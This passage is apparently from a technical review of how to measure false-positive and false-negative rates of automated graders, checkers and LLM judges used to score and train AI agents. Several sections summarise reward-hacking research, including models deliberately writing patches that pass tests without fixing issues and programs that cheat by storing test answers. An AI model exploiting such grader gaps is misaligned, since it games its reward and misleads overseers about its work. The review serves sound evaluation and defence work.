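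Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval for this estimate. Let p be the acceptance rate on n new outputs, s the corrected solve rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct outputs that the experts labelled. The variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + s² FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁] / J².

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the term with n, so reducing the other two requires more expert labels. A low J inflates all three. For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of labels, make a similar adjustment to p, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In their simulations of a judge with a 30% FPR and a 10% FNR, using 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true solve rate about 95% of the time,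 while intervals around the raw acceptance rate almost never did.

They also calculate how to divide the labels between wrong and correct outputs. When the error rates are low, the best ratio is about

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) √(FPR/FNR),

with preliminary error rates from a pilot of, for example, 10 outputs of each kind. For the 40% example, 400 labels should cover about 250 wrong outputs and 150 correct ones. The margin is then ±3.6 points, compared with ±3.8 for an even split. The difficulty is that experts learn whether an output is correct only by labelling it, so filling such quotas takes extra labels. Choi and colleagues note that their own comparison of costs leaves this screening out.

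The experts could instead ignore the judge and label 400 of the new outputs at random, which would give a margin of ±4.7 points. The correction gives a smaller margin here, but direct labelling is often more precise. When the two error rates are equal, the formula of Lee and colleagues implies that the correction can be more precise only if J is at least 0.71. With two 10% error rates, it is more precise only at solve rates between about 17% and 83%. On the weak agent's outputs, where the solve rate is 5%, the correction would need about three times as many labels as direct labelling to reach the same margin.

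Most of the judges tested so far fall short of the threshold. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges passed it on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences, although GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers. Only 6 of the 56 pairings saved labels on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The correction is therefore most attractive when labels already exist, usually from an earlier set of outputs.

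### When the error rates do not transfer

The correction remains valid if the solve rate changes, as Lee and colleagues show, provided that the FPR and FNR stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they differ between models. Suppose experts labelled model B's outputs and the developer applies the resulting rates to model A, whose true solve rate is s. With enough data, the error in A's corrected solve rate is

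[s × (recall on A − recall on B) + (1 − s) × (FPR on A − FPR on B)] / J on B.

Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Fiedler's clearest example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, on which Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. It accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct outputs but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its FPR was above 60% for both. In the judge's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind Qwen. After a correction with error rates measured on Qwen alone, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Because the correction used Qwen's recall for Gemma, it counted many of Gemma's correct but rejected outputs as wrong.

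Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and an interval for the difference. In biology this check would have given a clear warning, since J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. But the shared correction can mislead even when the models pass the check. On mathematics questions the interval for the difference included zero, yet the correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were within 0.3 points of each other. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but in biology the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

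Successive versions of one agent can differ enough to cause the same problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 software issues, using test results as the standard. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of this increase is noise, because the correction also divides sampling error by J. But the judges' error rates did change with the agent, since they accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same tasks.

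One reason is that agents produce different kinds of outputs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges had a recall of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of action sequences and 18% to 48% on the longest. The same judge will therefore have a lower recall on an agent that takes more steps. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) used error rates from a full test set to correct scores from easier subsets, which pushed 30 of 35 scores above 100%.

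Error rates estimated from too few labels can produce impossible corrected values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the two error rates for a film catalogue from 3 labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero.

Measuring separate error rates for short and long outputs, or for easy and hard ones, helps only if every group has enough labels. Ameur and colleagues divided action sequences into 48 groups by length, task type and tool use. Even with 4,800 labels, groups with at least five correct and five wrong examples covered only about 80% of the new agent's outputs.

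They recommend a random audit of the new outputs as the default. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 attempts, even though its error rates came from unlimited calibration data. Combining a random audit with the judge's verdicts kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle in a production system, taking the labels for measuring the model's error rates from the same random sampling design as the content. The outputs of a policy in training keep changing, so the estimate has to be repeated.

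### What the verdicts show without expert labels

Latent-class models estimate error rates from the graders' verdicts alone by treating the true label as an unknown. The Hui–Walter model, which researchers used in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, needs two tests and two populations. For a hybrid grader, the tests would be the checker and the judge, and the populations could be the outputs of two agents. For an agent with solve rate s,

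share that both accept = s × (checker's recall) × (judge's recall) + (1 − s) × (checker's FPR) × (judge's FPR),

and similar equations hold for the other three cells. The four shares add up to 1, so each agent supplies three independent figures. Two agents supply six, enough in principle to solve for two recalls, two FPRs and two solve rates. One agent supplies three figures for five unknowns.

The Dawid–Skene model works with a single population if there are at least three graders. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, it estimates how common each true label is and how often each grader confuses one label with another. With two possible labels, three graders produce eight patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent figures, enough to match the seven unknowns.

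Both models require the graders' errors to be independent once the true label is fixed. Hui–Walter also requires the two agents to have different solve rates and each grader to have the same error rates on both agents. The results of Fiedler and Li make the equal error rates doubtful.

Assuming that graders make independent errors is no safer. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that medical tests often violate this assumption because they work in similar ways or all miss mild cases. Language models share much of their training data, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that without independence their verdicts give only a range of possible values. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges in a panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though fewer than one such item would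 be expected if their errors were independent. A checker and a judge have less in common than two language models, but they can still fail on the same outputs. In the worked example, 1.7% of the wrong outputs are accepted by both, about five times the share expected if their errors were independent.

When judges make the same errors, a latent-class model can mistake their shared false positives for correct outputs. Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges whose errors became steadily more dependent. The average error of the solve rate estimated without expert labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With expert labels for a random 10% of the outputs, the average error stayed at or below 1 point.

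## Measuring the checker

A checker usually extracts the answer from the output, normalises it (turning "4.10 mm Hg" into 4.1, for example) and compares it with a reference answer. For code, it runs the program against tests instead. Each step can fail, and the reference answer or the tests can be wrong.

| Part | Example of an error on the drug task | How to test the part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Takes the 1,000 in "1,000 patients" as the estimate | A person marks the final answer in a sample of outputs, and the developer compares it with the extracted text |
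| Normalisation | Cannot read "4.2 mmHg." because of the full stop | Feed in rewritten copies of the reference answer |
| Comparison | Accepts 4.6 because the tolerance is 10% | Feed in clean numbers just inside and just outside the acceptable range |
| Reference or tests | The statistician used the wrong column, so 4.2 is wrong | An expert solves the task without seeing the reference |

To find out which part caused a wrong verdict, the developer can correct the parts one at a time and see when the verdict changes. Ray (2026) did something similar in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, using a deliberately faulty mathematics checker and 120 constructed wrong answers. The checker took the first number in the text as the answer, and it accepted 100 of the 120. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and then tightening the numeric tolerance cut it to zero. So extraction caused 72 of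 the errors and comparison caused 28. These counts depend on the cases Ray built, so they don't show how common either fault is in practice.

Extraction faults do occur in real checkers, though. Ray also ran math-verify, a widely used open-source library from Hugging Face, on 60 wrong answers. It accepted 10, all of which mentioned the right value in passing without giving it as the final answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can move scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

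### Correct answers that checkers reject

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers that developers use to train models on mathematics. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 answers from four models. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two volunteers, both classmates, then independently labelled 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs (kappa 0.93). Classmates can probably judge whether two short answers match, but GPT-4o and the volunteers all compared answers with the reference, so their labels can't show whether the reference itself was wrong.

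The table shows each checker's recall on answers from the strongest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last column comes from a fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average for mathematics | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
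| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (math-verify) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure of 86% is the average for VERL, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers can parse LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas, so they recognise more equivalent answers, but they still miss some. One checker rejected 45° when the reference was π/4, and a checker also rejected an answer in which the model had written out a binomial coefficient as a fraction.

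All three checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on mathematics, though at a solve rate of 80% that would still allow a false positive rate of about 4%.

Math-verify's recall averaged 92% on the two models that reason at length, well below its recall on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers are more complicated to compare. If they are right, recall measured on an older, weaker model overestimates recall on a newer, stronger one.

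*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines why checkers reject correct answers. It uses the 226,000 answers mentioned earlier, which a 7-billion-parameter model wrote and a checker called Prime Verifier rejected. An answer counted as correct only if two other language models both accepted it. A manual review of 200 such answers found one mistake. The review could not find correct answers that the two models had missed, so the true share of rejected answers that were correct may be higher than 38.5%. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality. Wrong rejections also slow training, because the model gets no reward for correct answers.

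### Testing a checker without experts

Metamorphic testing measures false rejections without expert labels. The tester rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing 1/2 as 2/4. The rewritten answer must still be correct, so any rejection by the checker is a false rejection.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applied 43 such transformations, including some that do change the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is designed to handle, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The last column below adds back the excluded forms, using Xin's rejection rates for them.

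| Configuration | Accepted, forms it is designed for | Accepted, all equivalent forms |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| String, numeric and symbolic comparison with SymPy | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string normaliser's lead disappears in the last column because it rejected every set and every unreduced fraction. Developers should use the column that matches the kinds of answers their tasks produce.

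Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections by math-verify's default setting, which accepted one half but rejected the same answer followed by a full stop. These errors are easy to fix once someone notices them.

The SymPy configuration accepted every rewrite on which it reached a verdict, but it crashed on or failed to parse the other 12.7%. If the training code gives a crash zero reward, it affects the policy the same way a rejection would. On wrong answers, crashes make a checker look better than it is. In Ray's tests, a validator called jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. Both authors therefore recommend reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which the checker returned a verdict.

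A checker's acceptance rate on rewrites can differ from its recall on real answers. Huang and colleagues measured 93% recall for math-verify on real answers, while Xin found that its default setting accepted only 79.9% of rewrites. This comparison suggests that rejection rates on rewrites can be higher than those on real outputs, since a test suite can be full of forms that models seldom write. Xin, however, describes them as a lower bound. To estimate the FNR, the developer has to weight each form by how often the policy's correct answers take it. For example, math-verify's default setting rejected 37% of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation. If 5% of a policy's correct answers had such changes, they would add about 2 percentage points to the FNR.

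The method also works with changes that make a correct answer wrong. Xin changed numerical reference answers by 1, and three configurations rejected all the altered answers. The SymPy configuration rejected all 1,081 with references below 10,000 but accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more. Its tolerance is 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. Its overall false positive rate of 16% on this test therefore mostly reflects the share of large numbers in the sample.

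### Tests that accept wrong programs

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program passes if its faults only show up on others. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this by writing more tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. The rest were false rejections by the extended suite, so treating its results as correct would have roughly doubled the apparent number of false acceptances.

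In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The patches were meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on additional inputs. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, ones that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests on 11 tasks (22.4%). An earlier version of the paper reported 28.6% because it also counted three tasks where the only "wrong" patches that passed were copies of the reference fix.

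The result depends heavily on the attacker. With access to part of the reference patch, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. Without that access, which a policy in training would not have, it succeeded on 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference can also be a valid alternative. If only differences on inputs that the issue describes are counted, the 57.8% falls to 21.8%.

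These figures are all shares of tasks and show what a determined attacker could get past the tests. Rajan also examined patches from agents that were trying to solve the task. In the data used to train one open coding model, 873 passing patches could be compared with the reference, and a model reviewer judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Among 1,344 passing patches by the leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, 12 (0.9%) were judged wrong. No person labelled these patches, and Rajan treats the DeepSWE count as a lower bound. Because both percentages are shares of accepted patches, they give a precision of about 93% and 99%, not an FPR.

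So the tests for many tasks have gaps that let wrong solutions pass, but agents seldom produce such solutions by accident. A later section discusses whether a policy learns to find these gaps during training.

### Wrong reference answers

If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects agents that get the task right and accepts any agent that repeats the mistake. Both error rates rise, and comparing more outputs with the same reference will not reveal why.

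Such mistakes are common even in well-known benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. Independent experts re-reviewed 50 tasks from BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, and revised the question, the reference answer or both in 17 of them. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, in *HLE-Verified*.

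Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, asked whether language models could find these defects more cheaply. Their tool gives a model a task's instructions, reference program, scoring script and environment, and asks it to look for inconsistencies. In ScienceAgentBench's 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one, the instructions required chemical structures in a text notation called SMILES, but the scoring script searched for drug names, so a correct answer could not pass.

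On the 50 BixBench tasks, five models together identified 20 of the 24 separate problems that the experts had corrected, for under $15. The best single model found 13. All five also found that one reference program silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged. But the models produced 383 findings in total, many of them duplicates or minor points, so an expert still has to sort through them.

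### Tolerances, units and valid alternatives

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a full audit of a data-analysis checker. In the benchmark it audits, an agent loads data from several sources and builds tables, and a script compares each column with a reference. A language model investigated 660 rejected columns, and a data engineer reviewed all of its reports.

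| Reason for the rejection | Columns |
|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | 442 |
| The agent's column was correct, but the script was too rigid | 156 |
| The task description was ambiguous | 32 |
| The reference was wrong | 30 |

In one of the 156, the task required a country's "growth rate". The agent gave it as a fraction (0.0441) and the reference had it as a percentage (4.41), so all 178 values in the column failed. Fixing the script and removing the 30 faulty references raised the number of tables the agent got right from 46 to 66 out of 203.

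Zanoli and colleagues also had three engineers label 50 columns without knowing the script's verdicts. With these labels and the weighting from the previous section, we can estimate the original script's FNR.

| Group | Columns | Labelled | Judged equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original script accepted | 1,572 | 15 | 15 |
| Only the repaired script accepted | 156 | 20 | 20 |
| Both scripts rejected | 474 | 15 | 7 |

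If the 156 were the only false rejections, the FNR would be 9%. But 7 of the 15 columns in the last row would represent about 221 more, which raises the estimate to 19%, with a range of roughly 15% to 24% from that row's sampling error alone. The engineers' labels conflict with the earlier review, which found the agent at fault in 442 of those 474 columns. The paper's account of this group is also inconsistent, since it reports that neither script agreed with the engineers on any of the 15. Labeling more columns from that group would be the best way to settle the question.

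The references were even harder to repair. Three engineers independently recalculated the 30 faulty columns from the source data, and pairs of them agreed on only 57.8% on average. Zanoli and colleagues deleted the columns because no single answer was defensible.

A developer should test whether a checker accepts correct answers with a unit added and whether it rejects the right number with the wrong unit. In Xin's tests, two of three configurations accepted every correct answer with a unit added, and the third accepted half. But a checker can score 100% on that test by ignoring the unit, in which case it would also accept 4.2 kPa when the correct answer is 4.2 mmHg, although 4.2 kPa is more than seven times as large.

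To test tolerances, Rajan damaged the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them, adding noise or replacing values with blanks. The graders for 35 tasks rejected everything that was clearly wrong. Four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond the task's stated precision, and one gave full marks when the key results were missing, because it checked only the number of rows and a minimum value. One of the loose graders accepted a map whose values were 34% too large. Rajan did not repair that grader because deciding how much error to allow the method requires domain knowledge.

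A percentage tolerance is also wrong for some quantities, such as counts, which should normally match exactly. The 1% rule in ESL-Bench allows an error of 0.042 mmHg on an effect of 4.2 mmHg, which is reasonable, but it would allow an error of 100 on a count of 10,000 patients.

The hardest cases are those where two sound methods give different numbers. One BixBench task asked for a comparison of gene expression between patients and controls, and the reference program adjusted for sex although the instructions didn't mention it. On the drug task, one statistician might adjust for age by regression and get 4.2, while another compares patients of similar ages and gets 3.9. A 2% tolerance around 4.2 rejects the second answer. Widening it to 8% accepts 3.9, but also every wrong number between 3.9 and 4.5. It is better to specify the method in the task, or to store a separate reference for each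 acceptable method and keep the tolerance narrow. If two or three experts analyse the data independently before anyone sets the tolerance, their results will show whether this is necessary.

### Which way a checker errs

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that match answers mostly reject too much, because correct answers can take forms the programmer didn't foresee. Programs that test only for a sign of success mostly accept too much. In one logic benchmark, the checker tested whether the model had labelled the examples correctly, not whether it had found the rule behind them. One trained model listed labels instead of stating a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

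Unit tests can accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Tests written by language models can be worse. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that ran properly (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. The faults Rajan traced included wrong import paths and a test that required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running every new test on a known correct solution catches these mistakes with almost no extra work.

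Some model-written checkers are more reliable. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs to check proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. An author with graduate training judged 177 real outputs, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and traced no error to a faulty program. With samples of this size, faulty programs could still account for up to about 3% of acceptances and 4% of rejections. Counterexamples are probably easier to check than software patches, because a program can compute directly whether an object has the required property, while whoever writes a test for a patch has to anticipate how a correct patch will behave.

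Experts should therefore initially spend more of their time on rejected outputs if the checker matches answers, and on accepted outputs if it runs a test suite or checks file structure. The drug task's checker matches a number, so experts should review its rejections first.

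## Measuring the judge

A checker normally gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same output, so its error rates are properties of its code. A judge's verdict on the paragraph in the drug task depends on the model, the prompt's wording, the information the judge receives and, usually, chance. An error rate for "GPT-4o as a judge" therefore means little on its own, because the rate depends on the whole configuration.

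### What to fix before measuring

Changing the model version can change the scores, even within one product line. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and made five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company. In all five, one model marked systematically more harshly than the other, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A provider also withdrew one of the models partway through the study. Sunkavalli recommends pinning the model version and regularly re-scoring a fixed set of outputs. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

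The prompt settles questions that the rubric leaves open. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to pass a criterion only if the output met every part of it, but to accept a single example where the criterion used "such as" or "including". Without that exception, the same model would probably fail outputs that it now passes. Rewording a prompt can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases, though this test covered only ten questions.

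A judge also needs access to whatever the criterion is about. Without the patient records, it can check whether the paragraph mentions an age difference but not whether there was one, unless the rubric supplies that fact. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. The judge received the paper, clarifications from its authors and the agent's files. When the files were too long to read in full, the judge ranked them by relevance and read only the top ten. A wrong verdict can therefore come from the file selection, which the developer can test by giving the judge the right file and asking again.

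The last choice is whether the judge marks the whole rubric in one call or each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verdicts on single criteria, found a large advantage for separate calls. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria it fails. GPT-4.1 scored 82% with separate calls and 70% with a single call.

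Much of that gap probably comes from how the benchmark was built. It includes only criteria on which four models, including GPT-4.1, disagreed when marking whole rubrics. The same four models then looked at each disputed criterion again, and wherever they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label. On the harder criteria, where two other models set the labels, separate calls were only about 4 points better. Mahmoud and colleagues found a difference of less than 1.5 points on medical criteria with expert labels. Separate calls cost more, so it makes sense to test them on a sample before using them everywhere.

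### Repeated runs and missing verdicts

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at the default temperature of 1, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. The share was only about 5% for the typical question, but more than a fifth for 28% of questions. Yagubyan had picked pairs of good responses that were close, so verdicts on ordinary outputs should be steadier. Temperature 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

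A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all repeats for 97.3% of responses, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but LLaMA's scores were further from the human scores than Qwen's were.

Taking a majority vote over several runs has the same limit. If a judge accepts a particular wrong paragraph on 30% of runs, a majority of 11 independent runs would accept it about 8% of the time. But if the judge accepts it on 70% of runs, the majority would accept it about 92% of the time. Voting reduces the noise but keeps the judge's usual verdict, right or wrong. It also changes the error rates, so a developer who plans to use single calls in training should measure single calls.

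Some runs produce no usable verdict because the judge breaks the required format or never commits to an answer. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 wrong outputs, accepts 90, rejects 810 and returns no usable verdict for 100. Its FPR is 10% if the developer drops the 100, 9% if they count as rejections and 19% if they count as acceptances. The right choice is to treat missing verdicts the same way the training code will. If the code treats them as "criterion not met", it is strict on ordinary criteria but lenient on those with negative weights, such as the one against claiming proof.

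Starace and colleagues had a second model read each of the judge's responses, extract the verdict and flag responses that contained no valid one. The second model can also fail, so a person should check a sample of its output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) first tests whether models can return well-formed verdicts, then measures accuracy only for those that pass. Missing verdicts need not be common. All 12 of Sunkavalli's judges returned readable scores on every one of more than 110,000 calls.

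### Errors on single criteria in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of their three-model panel on one small model's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 scientific prompts. The published figures are shares of all criteria, so converting them to an FPR and an FNR requires knowing what share of criteria the responses actually met. The two conversion columns use an assumed share of 30%, because Mahmoud and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the same model met about 29% of medical criteria by weight.

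| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Medical FPR | Medical FNR | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 6% | 10% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 11% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 7% | 15% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 23% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 53% | 3% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

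Suppose that 300 of 1,000 medical criteria are met and 700 are unmet. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, wrongly credits 103 of the unmet criteria (15%) and wrongly denies 68 of the met ones (23%). It makes more wrong credits than wrong denials because there are more unmet criteria, but it is more likely to get a met criterion wrong. These rates depend on the assumed share of met criteria, and would be equal if that share were 40% instead of 30%.

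The raw shares are still useful because they show how much each judge changes the average score. GPT-4o-mini raises it from 30% to 33.5%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B raises it to 66%.

The panel may be wrong in some of these disagreements. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, GPT-OSS-120B reached a macro-F1 of 0.80, the same as the panel members, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.76. The gap between the weak and strong judges is therefore much smaller when measured against experts than against the panel, and there is no evidence that the panel members are individually better than GPT-OSS-120B. The experts marked responses from older models under different rubrics, so their labels don't show which of the disagreements in the table were the judge's mistakes.

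### What the wrong credits have in common

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases in which two of these judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly gave credit during training runs. The examples below are from the drug task.

| Failure | Share | Example of a wrong credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the effect and its uncertainty, and the paragraph gives only the effect |
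| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning that age may explain part of the fall, and the paragraph only lists the patients' ages |
| Matching the topic and not the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the fact that treated patients were younger, and the paragraph says that age affects blood pressure |

In nearly all of the first group (32.9% of the total), the criterion joined two conditions and the judge checked only one, even though the prompt told the judges to require every part. Splitting such criteria in two before measuring would probably remove many of these errors. Comparing the judge with the expert labels would then also show which half it overlooks.

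A language model wrote the explanation of each failure and a smaller one sorted the explanations, so the shares are too uncertain to justify three digits. The list covers only cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, so a developer who wants to know why a judge denies credit for criteria that an output meets has to read those cases separately.

### Judges against human labels

RubricEval contains 3,486 verdicts on whether a response followed one part of its instructions. On the 1,452 hard items, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.12, since balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2. On the easy items it scored 84%, a J of 0.69. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% on the hard items.

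These figures don't measure how often a judge errs in ordinary use, because Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the four models initially agreed. The hard scores also favour some models. The labels came from o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wherever those two agreed, so o3 was partly scored against its own labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 56%, was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the hard set. Two people who labelled 160 items from the benchmark agreed with its labels 85% of the time (kappa 0.70), so a judge that matched them perfectly would score only about 85%.

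Pan and colleagues also built a smaller set of 506 items with human labels. When the four models were unanimous, they were right on 96.6% of the items. On the disputed ones, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, and the best single model, o3, was right 79.9% of the time. So disagreement between judges is a good sign that a criterion is difficult, but unanimous verdicts can still be wrong.

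JudgeEval, the part of *PaperBench* that tests judges, uses labels from experts who graded each requirement in attempts to replicate five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the experts on 83% of requirements, GPT-4o on 74% and GPT-4o-mini on 63%, compared with 48% for random guessing. These judges date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The results for each type of requirement are more useful for a hybrid grader. The F1 score of o3-mini was 0.94 on whether the results matched the paper's, 0.82 on whether the code had run and 0.72 on whether the code was a correct implementation. The judge did best on the requirements closest to what a program could check. In a hybrid grader, the checker would take over many of these, so the judge's average over all requirements would overstate its accuracy on the ones left to it. The developer should measure the judge only on the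 criteria it will decide.

### Which way judges err

All five candidate judges in medicine and science gave more wrong credits than wrong denials. GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, did the opposite. Judged against the other two members' verdicts, it wrongly credited 1.0% of medical criteria and wrongly denied 3.5%. Pan and colleagues saw a similar split when three judges marked the same responses. The older GPT-4o passed 80%, while the newer GPT-5.1 passed 55%. With separate calls and written reasoning, the three judges' pass rates narrowed to between 62% and 74%. These responses had no human labels, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o was too lenient or GPT-5.1 too strict.

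In JudgeEval, o1-mini had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.76, while o3-mini had 0.83 for both. Starace and colleagues report these figures as macro-averages. If they averaged only over papers, o1-mini's higher precision suggests that it leaned towards rejecting. If they also averaged over the two verdicts, the gap shows only that o1-mini gave the rarer verdict too seldom. The raw counts of true and false positives and negatives would have shown whether it leaned towards rejecting.

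A judge that looks too strict may be following the criterion more closely than the human raters did. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave the top factuality level to 50 of 120 answers, while one judge gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored. In two of the disputed cases, the human label departed from the criterion's wording, and three language-model judges all identified the same false claim in the answer, for instance that an SD card needs no power supply.

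Correlation with human scores doesn't show how harsh or lenient a judge is. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000. Two judges with the same correlation can therefore have very different error rates when a fixed pass mark turns scores into verdicts.

### Rare but severe errors

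Suppose 20 of 1,000 paragraphs on the drug task recommend a dangerous dose, and the judge misses all 20. If each paragraph has 12 criteria, those 20 wrong verdicts out of 12,000 lower the judge's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Average accuracy gives each verdict equal weight, so a failure that might matter more than all the others barely changes it.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) shows the same thing with real data. It tests whether judges can spot programs that cheat, for example by storing the answers to the tests. Only about a dozen of the 308 programs did this or used a similar shortcut. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged about 97% of the programs correctly, but 6 of its 8 mistakes were letting through an illegitimate program, so it missed about half of them. A judge that never flagged anything would have been correct about 96% of the time.

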